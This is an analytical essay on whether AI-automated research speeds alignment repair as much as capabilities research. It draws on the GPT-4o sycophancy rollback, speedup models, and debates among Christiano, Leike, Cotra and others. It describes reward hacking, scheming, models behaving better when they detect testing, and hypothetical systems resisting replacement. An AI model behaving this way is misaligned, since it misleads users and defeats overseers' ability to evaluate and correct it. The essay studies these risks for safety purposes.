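# Whether automated research speeds alignment repair as much as capability gains

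## What is being compared

In artificial intelligence, automated research means that AI agents carry out steps of AI research. They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. An agent is a language model that can run programs and work through a long task with little supervision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts as automation everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that handles the whole pipeline. Current practice lies in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system the company calls an automated research intern, which can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or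 release a system.

A company can use such agents for two kinds of work. Capabilities research enables AI models to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. In alignment repair, people or agents detect when a model does not behave as its developers intend, diagnose the problem, fix it and confirm that the fix holds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment in its glossary as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model can therefore be very capable but badly aligned, and making it more capable need not improve its alignment.

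Automation might speed up alignment repair and capability research equally, or it might speed up one more than the other. Knowing what each kind of work involves helps explain why some people expect a difference.

### How a repair goes

A repair has five stages: detecting a failure, diagnosing its cause, proposing a fix, validating it and signing it off. A well-documented failure at OpenAI in April 2025 involved all five.

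OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on a Thursday and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it was more likely to flatter or validate users even when this involved giving them inaccurate or harmful information. Besides complimenting users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for virtually any idea, including delusions.

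**Detection** came late. Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks, including automatic evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The scores generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. A few expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although people in the company had been discussing the risk for a while. The problem was clear by Sunday, after two days of public use.

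GPT-4o's failure was easy to detect in one respect, because anyone who read a handful of its answers could see it. Scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a hidden objective while appearing to cooperate, would be much harder to detect. A scheming model would behave well where its developers look, and user complaints might never reveal the problem. Nobody has suggested that GPT-4o was scheming, but alignment repair has to cover both kinds of failure, and detecting them takes very different work.

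**Diagnosis** led back to the training process. In reinforcement learning, which is part of a chat model's training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company reasonably hedged this account. It is a causal claim, and the clean way to test it is to train the model again with and without the suspected change, which takes time and computing power.

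The suspected mechanism is close to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI meant a thumbs-up to show that an answer had been useful, but the model could also earn one by agreeing with the user.

OpenAI's emergency fix had two steps. Late on the Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to try to soften the worst of the behaviour. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Neither step repaired the training process that had produced the failure, and the rollback also undid any improvements from the update. For the longer term, OpenAI proposed refining its core training techniques to steer the model away from sycophancy.

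To **validate** a fix, somebody has to show that the failure is gone and that the change has broken nothing else. A rollback needs little validation because the public has already used the earlier version, but a retrained model needs a lot. After the April update, which had not been tested for sycophancy, OpenAI undertook to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It is fairly clear how such a test could work. It could present the same question from two users with opposite opinions and count how often the answer shifts towards the opinion of the user asking. Scheming has no obvious equivalent test, because a scheming model would also produce a good score. Some of the work that people want to check, such as a long piece of research by an AI agent, may also be too long or too difficult for them to judge unaided. Scalable oversight methods use AI help to let people judge such work.

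The last stage is **sign-off**, when accountable people decide that the evidence is good enough to train, use or release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh good scores and satisfied trial users against the unease of a few testers. It decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call". It then changed its rules so that behaviour problems can block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative.

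### How a capability gain goes

Capabilities research also runs in a loop, with fewer stages. A researcher has an idea, tests it in an experiment, and scales it up if the score is good. Suppose a researcher thinks a different mix of training data would make a model better at programming. An agent can write the code and train a small model on the new mix. A benchmark, here a fixed set of programming problems with automatic tests, then shows whether the small model solves more problems than before. If it does, the researcher tries the change on a larger model. If the larger model also improves, the change goes into the big training run for the company's next product.

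In OpenAI's fuller account of the same process, researchers have to design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest, so some repair work already happens inside the capabilities loop. Alignment work can also advance capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. The two kinds of work thus differ in purpose, but some results count as both.

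Much of the daily work is also the same, since both loops need people or agents who can write training code, keep experiments running and interpret the results. The clearest difference is in how researchers find out whether something has worked. In the programming example, they learn nearly all of this from a single automatic benchmark run. In the sycophancy case, the automatic scores were favourable but the model was still unfit for release. The difference is smaller than these examples suggest, because benchmarks mislead capabilities researchers too, partly through reward hacking, and a failure like sycophancy becomes fairly easy to score once somebody thinks to write the test.

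### Speedup, and why the ratio matters

Speedup is the calendar time a given amount of research progress takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. If an advance that would take twelve months without AI takes four with it, the speedup is three.

This is a stricter measure than the ones that people often quote. Researchers may write code ten times faster without progress going ten times faster, because progress has other inputs. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference. Labour is one input to the discovery of better algorithms, and computing power for experiments is another. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the speedup of discovery is the square root of the speedup of labour when experimental computing power does not change:

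$$S_{\text{discovery}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{labour}}}$$

Speeding up labour fourfold then only doubles the pace of discovery. Better algorithms are only part of capabilities progress, which also depends on the computing power used in training. On these assumptions, Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers' labour roughly four to nine times faster to double the overall pace. Doubling matters in practice because the Anthropic safety policy that Cotra discusses treats capabilities progress at twice its fastest earlier sustained rate as "dramatic" acceleration, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

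The same caution applies to repair, and any stage that agents cannot speed up also limits the overall speedup. Suppose a repair takes ten weeks, two for each of its five stages, and agents do four of the stages ten times faster but cannot help with the fifth. The repair now takes 2.8 weeks, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the four stages took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed five. OpenAI similarly expects that, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks in its research generally.

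There is little dispute that AI helps with safety work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists several ways it already does, including checking models' outputs during training and monitoring their reasoning for signs of reward hacking. But repair can get faster and still lose ground to capabilities research. Suppose a company produces a new generation of its model every twelve months and needs six months to find and repair the serious failures in each one. AI then speeds up its capabilities research fourfold, so a new generation arrives every three months. If repair also goes four times faster, it takes six weeks, which is still half of each interval. If repair goes only twice as fast, it takes three months and uses up the whole interval. If it goes one and a half times as fast, it takes four months, and the next generation arrives before the company has finished repairing the last.

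In general, write $c$ for the speedup of capabilities research and $r$ for the speedup of repair. Repair fits into the interval between generations as long as

$$\frac{r}{c} \geq \frac{\text{old repair time}}{\text{old interval}}$$

which for the imaginary company means a ratio of at least one half. Everything turns on the ratio $r/c$, and $r$ by itself settles very little.

A ratio of one, meaning equal speedups on both sides, isn't necessarily safe either, because it only preserves the existing balance. A company with time to spare could tolerate a somewhat lower ratio, but one that was already releasing models with unrepaired failures would keep releasing them, and faster. The calculation also assumes that each generation is as easy to repair as the last, and more capable models may well fail in ways that are harder to find. Pachocki worries that progress in generalisable alignment "may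 not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence, which implies that alignment needs to progress faster than general intelligence rather than at the same rate.

The comparison matters because it affects how long people have to correct a mistake. GPT-4o's sycophancy was relatively easy to correct because it showed within days and OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore. If models improve faster, their capabilities grow more in each week that a fault goes uncorrected, and developers may be building the next model using one whose faults they have not yet found. Carlsmith describes two interacting feedback loops. In one, more capable AI does better capabilities research, which produces still more capable AI. In the other, AI that is safe to use helps people make the next, stronger AI safe to use. If alignment research has to wait for human labour and capabilities research does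 not, Carlsmith expects developers to end up quickly with systems too capable to control, unless they hold back capabilities on a large scale. That warning applies at least if alignment turns out to be fairly hard. If most failures prove as visible and reversible as GPT-4o's sycophancy, slower repair would do much less harm.

Some argue that automated research speeds up alignment repair and capability gains alike, because AI assistance is about as useful for both. This argument is associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Others expect repair to fall behind because its results are harder to verify, it gets less computing power, and people must still judge whether the model is safe. A third view is that the answer depends on how a fix can be checked. Repair may keep pace where an automatic score captures the failure but lag where only people can judge whether the fix worked.

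## The case that both speed up alike

Paul Christiano made the argument in a dispute about how suddenly AI could become dangerous. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed with much of it but thought Yudkowsky had the order of events wrong. As Christiano read him, Yudkowsky expected AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they could make outstanding contributions in other fields, including alignment research. Capabilities would then advance quickly while alignment research continued at the pace of a few people.

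Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI will improve AI in much the way people do, by doing research. He expected AI to help in small ways with suggesting ideas, noticing their flaws and proposing changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. His symmetry argument is that by the time AI could double that pace, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, "accelerating the timetable for both alignment and capabilities".

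Christiano said he was stating most of his disagreements without argument, and this one is a forecast with a plausible mechanism. It responds to a particular scenario in which AI improves itself while safety research makes no progress. If AI helps both capability and safety research, the main premise of that scenario is false.

The argument doesn't require AI to favour alignment. In a forum exchange, a sceptic pointed out that better hardware or coding assistance might bring misaligned AI sooner, and asked whether the help would have to be more useful for alignment than for its opposite. Christiano answered that future AI could automate both his own job and those of capabilities researchers. He thought it was reasonable to want AI that speeds up good developments at the same rate as dangerous technology.

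### From one useful system to a chain of successors

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, turned a similar intuition into a plan the same year. He proposed a minimum viable product for alignment, borrowing the start-up term for the simplest useful version of a product. It would be an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and people would use it to align more capable systems. Leike reasoned that people can solve only a small share of all problems, and that this share may include building a good research assistant but not completely solving alignment.

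Leike's requirements for the assistant were fairly low. It needn't be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It doesn't need access to the open internet, and it doesn't have to reveal everything it knows, as long as some of what it offers is useful. Leike acknowledged that a system able to do alignment research is probably close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general, and that it might speed up general progress more than alignment. He thought AI would start to automate capabilities research at about that time anyway, so building the assistant wouldn't change the overall pace.

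The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes an OpenAI team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to build a trustworthy human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

Leike, by now at Anthropic, thinks the first half of this is close, and writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the automated alignment researcher is "in sight". At the beginning of 2025 people at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand, and a year later Claude, the company's model, wrote almost all of it. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly by itself, read most of the transcripts, and had passed the brainstorming interview the alignment team gives researchers. Leike expects the remaining steps to be a series of small improvements, which would let Anthropic adjust its safeguards as it goes.

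The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the idea furthest. It imagines running 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 researcher-years of work every calendar year. Each generation would only have to build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, and the successor would then do the same, so the emulations wouldn't have to align a superintelligence straight away.

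The post also describes a version that starts from AI that is only partly aligned. Developers first train agents on machine learning research tasks that would take a human expert about 12 months, where people can still check whether the agents followed instructions. They then ask those agents to build a system that follows instructions on 24-month tasks. This works only if building the 24-month system is itself a 12-month task. The post suggests two ways for weaker agents to train a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could together grade the work of one 24-month agent. Or the weaker agents could give it forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers, which would let them grade it on questions they couldn't have solved.

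A caveat in a footnote is that all this labour might not include much serial research, in which each result depends on the one before. One participant in a related forum discussion supposed that making the first smarter-than-human systems safe might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. The 10,000 emulations could supply those 150,000 researcher-years in a year and a half, but each would have done only 15 years of work. The plan looks excellent if the research can run in parallel, but 15 years may be far too few if it needs long chains of dependent results.

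Something like this view is now close to official policy. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role as the systems improve.

### What has to be true

The speedups can match only if alignment repair draws on much the same skills as capabilities research, and a large part of it clearly does. Leike observed in 2022 that most of the time people spend on empirical alignment research resembles time spent on machine learning research generally. Cotra says that the friends of hers who get big speedups from AI are safety researchers, and she considers their projects on aligning and controlling models among the most important things for early AI researchers to help with.

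The overlap is weaker for conceptual work, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system much smarter than its testers is aligned. Cotra expects AI to be worse at tasks further from software engineering and machine learning. But some skills that models lack for this work, such as reasoning well about questions with no known answer, would also help with the harder parts of capabilities research. If so, a model that acquires them will speed up both, roughly as the symmetry argument predicts.

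There must also be a window in which AI transforms safety research but isn't yet too powerful to control. Cotra calls this the fundamental assumption, and the window must last six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. If an AI became vastly superhuman within days or weeks of crossing some threshold, nobody would have time to use it. She also describes an unlucky sequence in which AI becomes brilliant at AI research but nothing else, not even the closely related parts of safety research. Capabilities would speed up for months with no matching help for alignment, and then a narrow system might find a design for a general one.

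Christiano expects a window because developers constantly train and select for impressive-looking work. A system that hid its abilities would lose out to one that showed them, so slightly weaker versions of any dangerous ability should appear first. This is a fairly good argument against sudden surprises, but it gives less reason to think the slightly weaker versions will be strong enough to solve the hard parts of alignment.

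Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. They argue in their book that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that one smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until someone had. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that agents that people can trust with one-year research tasks would be enough. One commenter under the post doubted that such agents would be so tame, because anything able to do a valuable year of research is probably a general reasoner, which can ask why it is doing the research and what else it might do. In the forum discussion of Leike's proposal, a participant who thought the plan extremely important still gave only about even odds that AI would make real progress on alignment before self-improvement became critical.

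So far, events have followed the order Christiano expected, at least for everyday research help. Models that write nearly all of a team's code have arrived, and nobody has permanently lost control of them. This is only weak evidence about the later stages, when models would have to help with problems that people cannot solve.

Some people expect cheap AI labour to help alignment more than capabilities, because alignment is short of people. Leike wrote in 2022 that his field had many more promising projects than researchers. Automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. Christiano thinks that society has put very little total effort into alignment, which would leave plenty of easy results for new workers to find.

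In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (2026), Jan Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed them up. One factor was whether progress is limited by labour, which AI can supply, or by computing power, which it mostly can't. On this factor, the safety areas average about 8.1 and the capabilities areas about 4.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 means most open to a speedup. This supports the view that alignment has more to gain, but his other factors mostly favour capabilities research, and overall he expects most areas of it to speed up tenfold first. The scores are judgements that combine Wehner's own ratings with those of three AI models, and he warns that the method is very uncertain.

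Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 that gives a rough measure of how much AI tools were helping alignment research. Managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the tools made each remaining person 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. That is well short of a doubling, but the poll reflects models that are now a year old, and managers may have been cautious about giving up colleagues.

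### What equal speed buys

Suppose the premises hold and the two speedups are exactly equal, so that the ratio $r/c$ is one and AI only preserves the existing balance. Let $A$ be the amount of alignment progress and $C$ the amount of capability progress, and let $a$ and $c$ be the yearly rates at which they would grow without AI. (Here $c$ is a rate of progress, whereas in $r/c$ it stood for a speedup.) AI multiplies these rates by speedups $s_A$ and $s_C$:

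$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a\,s_A, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = c\,s_C$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gets rid of time:

$$\frac{dA}{dC} = \frac{a}{c}\cdot\frac{s_A}{s_C}$$

The left-hand side is the alignment progress made per unit of capability progress. When $s_A = s_C$, the last fraction equals one and the speedup disappears from the equation. The world then passes through the same combinations of alignment and capability as it would have without AI, only sooner, so the speedup does not change whether people win the race.

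As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the necessary alignment repair would take 8 years without AI and capabilities would reach a dangerous level in 10.

| Case | Speedup of capabilities | Speedup of repair | Repair finished after | Danger point after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1 | 1 | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years to spare |
| Equal speedups | 10 | 10 | 0.8 years | 1 year | 2.4 months to spare |
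| Repair slightly slower | 10 | 8 | 1 year | 1 year | none |
| Repair half as fast | 10 | 5 | 1.6 years | 1 year | 7.2 months late |
| Repair at human speed | 10 | 1 | 8 years | 1 year | 7 years late |

The bottom row shows the situation Christiano was arguing against, in which capabilities go ten times faster while alignment continues at its old pace. Alignment then finishes seven years too late, whereas with equal speedups it finishes in time. It also finishes in time with no AI help, but equal speedups cut the margin from 2 years to about 2.4 months. Any step that can't go faster, such as a three-month review by people, would fit easily within the 2-year margin but exceed the 2.4-month one.

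Christiano concedes to Yudkowsky that AI help "doesn't make the problem go away", because if people don't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AI systems would. In the model, this is a race people would have lost without AI help. If repair needs 12 years and the danger point is 10 years away, speeding up both tenfold means repair finishes 2.4 months late instead of two years late, which is no better if the failure is irreversible.

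Equal speedups do help a losing side in one respect, because they shorten the pause it needs. Without AI, the people in this second race would have to halt capabilities research for two years to let repair catch up. With tenfold speedups, a halt of 2.4 months would be enough, provided that the AI researchers kept working on alignment throughout. A pause of a few months is still difficult to arrange among competing companies and countries, but it seems much less hopeless than one lasting years. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes use of this when it suggests that AI systems short of time might gain some through a short domestic or international pause, and that one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human work.

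If society gains confidence that an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI progress driven by AI research) has begun, Cotra wants it to redirect as much AI labour as possible from capabilities to protective work. She notes that the leading company has no selfish reason to do this, since a rival could catch up. The speedup of alignment therefore depends on how people choose to use their agents as well as on what the agents are good at.

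Timing matters too, because progress on both sides accumulates. Wehner contrasts a world where AI speeds up capabilities tenfold in 2030 and alignment only in 2032 with one where the order is reversed. The speedups are eventually equal in both, but the first world is a good deal more dangerous. In the example above, if capabilities speed up tenfold at once and repair does so six months later, the danger point still arrives after a year. By then, repair has progressed by half a year at the old speed and the equivalent of five years at the new one. That is 5.5 of the 8 years of work needed, so repair isn't finished in time. With these numbers, it finishes in time only if its speedup starts no more than about 2.7 months after that of capabilities.

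The model also assumes that AI multiplies whatever progress people were making already. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes this from an additive picture, in which AI contributes progress of its own on top of what people do. If AI adds an amount $x$ to the rate of alignment progress and $y$ to that of capability progress, then

$$\frac{dA}{dC} = \frac{a + x}{c + y}$$

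Once AI does most of the research, the human rates $a$ and $c$ hardly matter and the ratio is close to $x/y$. For example, a company with 10 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers might acquire 2,200 agents, each as productive as a person. If it divides them in the old proportion, 200 to alignment and 2,000 to capabilities, the balance stays at one to ten. If it divides them equally, it has 1,110 workers on alignment and 1,200 on capabilities, or nearly one to one. The equal split is the strongest argument that a small field gains most from abundant labour, but it depends on the company's willingness to divide the agents that way, and it leaves out the computing power that their experiments need.

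### How closely the two are coupled

Commenters under Christiano's post questioned whether the two timetables are tied together. One argued that AI speeds up work that people know how to direct it at, mainly tasks with a clear measure of success, such as how well a newly trained model performs. People know much less about how to direct it at alignment, or at science and philosophy that other people can follow. Finding relevant papers ten times more easily would help alignment researchers a little, but it wouldn't make their field ten or a hundred times faster if the important steps still depended on human thinking.

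Another commenter added that AI also speeds up developments nobody aimed it at, and that most of this accidental progress will be dangerous because far more of the possible developments are dangerous than are useful for alignment. The first commenter replied that the accidental gains would mostly be general abilities, useful for nearly any purpose. If people could redirect all of those to alignment, as Christiano seemed to be hoping, the two timetables would be strongly coupled, but whether they can is an open question.

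Christiano has a partial answer. He thinks that in nearly every field checking a result is much easier than producing it, which would let people aim AI at alignment without a numerical score, by looking at what it produced and keeping the good parts. He has retracted another claim, though. His post originally suggested that AI systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they had a superhuman understanding of the world. A commenter called this a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong. He still thought that AI's contribution might be large relative to that of people, while leaving them plenty of room to contribute.

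A similar doubt applies to the chain of successors. A critic of the 2025 post argued that different levels of capability bring different kinds of alignment problem, so success with one generation may not carry over to the next. For example, a technique that stops a model from inventing facts does little for sycophancy. The critic also pointed out that small risks compound. If alignment has an independent 98% chance of surviving each step between generations, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and slightly less than a 50% chance of surviving 35. The post's defence is that the labour available for oversight grows along with the capability that needs overseeing, so each step stays about as hard as the last. Even if the amount of labour keeps pace, it may not be the right kind.

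Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, across several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. But the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. In terms of the model, $dA/dC$ is positive, but the amount of alignment people need rises faster with $C$ than $A$ does. Speeding up both sides equally wouldn't change $dA/dC$, which Barak's own research aims to increase. He expects AI to help with that but not to be a "magic bullet", and he doesn't think people can safely wait for it, because companies will meanwhile be using AI for work with higher and higher stakes, including capabilities research.

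## The case that repair falls behind

People who expect repair to fall behind mostly accept that AI already helps alignment researchers, but they doubt it will help them as much or as soon as it helps capabilities researchers. They attribute the difference to the nature of the work, so they expect it to last even when agents become much better at research.

### How each side learns that something worked

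The main reason, given by a commenter under Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, is that capabilities are easier to evaluate than alignment. The commenter argued that people can ultimately assess capabilities with fairly easy measures, such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, but can assess alignment only with their own judgement, which may be faulty. The commenter concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work at automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed and thought this very possible.

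Many questions in capabilities research have no automatic score either. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note that Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example "is this a good research idea?" Nobody can score that directly, but a good idea eventually improves a benchmark result, so researchers can judge it by its effects.

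Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what happens in a body. The trade-off is fairly mild in capabilities research. A company that wants an AI to make money could reward it for the value of a virtual trading account, then a real trading account, then the valuation of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but even at the last step a reckless company could try something, look at the result and adjust.

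Alignment may have no such sequence of steps. The direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the model. The safe substitutes are poor, because an AI rewarded for research that looks good to human evaluators learns to produce research that looks good, whether or not it is. Griffin doesn't claim that automating capabilities is safe, only that collecting the feedback isn't what makes it dangerous.

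Some alignment failures do have feedback that is direct and reasonably safe. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy by releasing the model, and fixed the problem within days. Griffin's worry applies to failures that a model conceals, or that appear only in models too powerful to test by releasing them.

Capabilities and alignment researchers also have to prove different things. A capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, and usually cares about its average performance. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), an alignment researcher has to show what a system cannot be made to do, including by people trying to make it misbehave. A benchmark score of 99.9% may be enough for a capabilities researcher, but an alignment researcher mostly needs to know about the other 0.1%.

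Showing that something is rare takes a lot of testing. If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual rule of thumb for the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If 500 million people each asked a chatbot one question a week, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 500,000 failures a week. This bound also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, which is false if attackers search for weak spots or if the model behaves differently when it notices a test.

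Simon Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) collects evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a version of Claude spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in up to 33% of cases. Anthropic later used detectors that read the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model during testing. In 29% of transcripts, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Suppressing the internal signal made misaligned behaviour modestly more common, so some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model believing it was being tested.

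Lermen also cites contrary evidence from 2025. One finding was that reasoning models gave more unsafe answers when they seemed to think they were being tested, and a separate study found no concerning level of stealth or situational awareness in the leading models. Those results concern older models, and the detector results show why nobody should rely on a model's statements about its own awareness.

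Lermen contrasts this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with automatic tests. The best published model solved about 20% of them when the benchmark came out in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. An agent can keep improving against such a score. Reward hacking is a way to fake a high one, so Lermen's claim that a model cannot do so is a little too strong. But customers soon notice if a model can program only on the benchmark, and the developer loses money. Alignment has few scores of this kind. Honesty, not seeking power, and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) are all hard to define, let alone measure. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has some benchmarks, but they test particular tools and don't show whether a model is safe.

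#### Does poor feedback slow agents more than people?

None of this is enough to show that the ratio $r/c$ will be below one. Speedup compares research with AI to research without it, and human alignment researchers also lack a clear score, as a commenter under Griffin's note pointed out. Poor feedback would explain why alignment has always been slow, but it lowers the *speedup* only if it hinders agents more than it hinders people.

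There are two reasons to think alignment repair falls behind. First, developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so the models get best at work that resembles those tasks. Lermen thinks this training suits capabilities research much better than alignment. Second, people have to check the agents' research, and they have to work out from the finished product what they would have learned by doing the research themselves. One commenter on an essay by Lermen expected this checking to take so much skilled labour that AI would be unlikely to speed alignment research up more than threefold. The commenter had no method for calculating this and called it an intuition. They also thought AI might slow the field down if some mistakes got past the reviewers.

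Carlsmith is more hopeful about training. He divides research into three kinds: work that raises a number, normal science with experiments to learn from, and conceptual research that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle. He thinks much alignment research is like the normal science done in biology or physics, where human evaluation has a decent record. He also expects the market to push companies to solve the evaluation problems there, since they will want AI that is good at science. He worries most about the conceptual research, which is closer to philosophy or forecasting the distant future. Another commenter explained that bad ideas in philosophy can last forever because researchers can't keep collecting evidence until even the doubters give in, as they can in biology.

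If Carlsmith is right, poor feedback slows only some kinds of repair, and how much that matters depends on how many dangerous failures need conceptual work to fix. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that undetected errors in tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear criterion of success could produce a catastrophically misleading safety assessment, even if no AI is scheming.

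### Failures that allow no second attempt

The commenter under Carlsmith's essay also argued that it is very hard to derail progress in capabilities permanently, because people can always recover from a failure and try again, which isn't always true with alignment.

The difference matters a great deal for automation, because much of what cheap research labour provides is more attempts. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success. If failures do no lasting harm, a team that makes ten independent attempts succeeds with probability

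$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} \approx 0.89$$

If the first failure is irreversible, the chance of success is 20%, and making attempts ten times faster does not raise it. Automated research can then help only by making the first attempt more likely to work, for example through experiments on weaker models where failure is still survivable.

Lermen describes what an irreversible failure would look like. At present a developer can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, and the newer version did nothing to stop it. A misaligned system far more capable than people might misrepresent its intentions, resist changes and prevent its own replacement. It is not clear that any of the usual remedies would then be available.

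How much weight to give this depends on whether work on weaker models is good preparation for aligning stronger ones. Griffin treats this as one of the main points in dispute, and splits it into how much experimental work on current models has taught people about aligning superhuman ones, and whether models will improve smoothly or in jumps. One reply to his note was optimistic about the second question, since AI progress has so far been rapid but very continuous, and companies now release models more often with smaller gaps between them. Smooth progress does make it more likely that a failure will show up first in a weaker model, where people can still fix it. It helps less with a failure that appears only once a model is capable enough to get away with it.

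Griffin also objects to asking whether alignment research can go "as fast as" capabilities research, because the two have no common unit of progress. He writes that what matters is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before that level arrives. The ratio $r/c$ avoids part of this problem because it compares each kind of research with its own earlier pace, but using it assumes that each generation needs about the same amount of repair. If the last generation needs a repair that has to work on the first attempt, the ratio is too optimistic.

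### Work that cannot be divided

A forum post also bases its argument on serial research, the weak point in the plan for 10,000 emulations. The post argues against researchers who justify capabilities work by saying that it helps alignment even more.

In the post's example, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces of serial work that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If advanced AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 divisible person-years.

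These numbers are illustrative, but the post gives reasons to expect that some alignment work is of this kind. It compares the work to developing general relativity, which the post argues somebody could do only by spending years rebuilding the relevant concepts. Fields also sometimes settle on slightly wrong concepts and move on only when a new generation learns the techniques and sees the problem differently. Alignment might need several such rounds. By contrast, many people can share the work of observing how existing models behave.

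The post was about human researchers, and AI changes the calculation because agents can think faster as well as being more numerous. Let $W$ be the total work in person-years, $L$ the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in years, $N$ the number of agents, and $v$ how many times faster than a person each one works. The job then takes at least

$$T \geq \max\left(\frac{W}{N v},\ \frac{L}{v}\right)$$

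With 10,000 agents working at ten times human speed, the 1,000 person-years would take about four days if all the work were divisible. The 25-year chain would still take two and a half years, and adding another million agents wouldn't shorten it. That is longer than Cotra's window of six months or a year.

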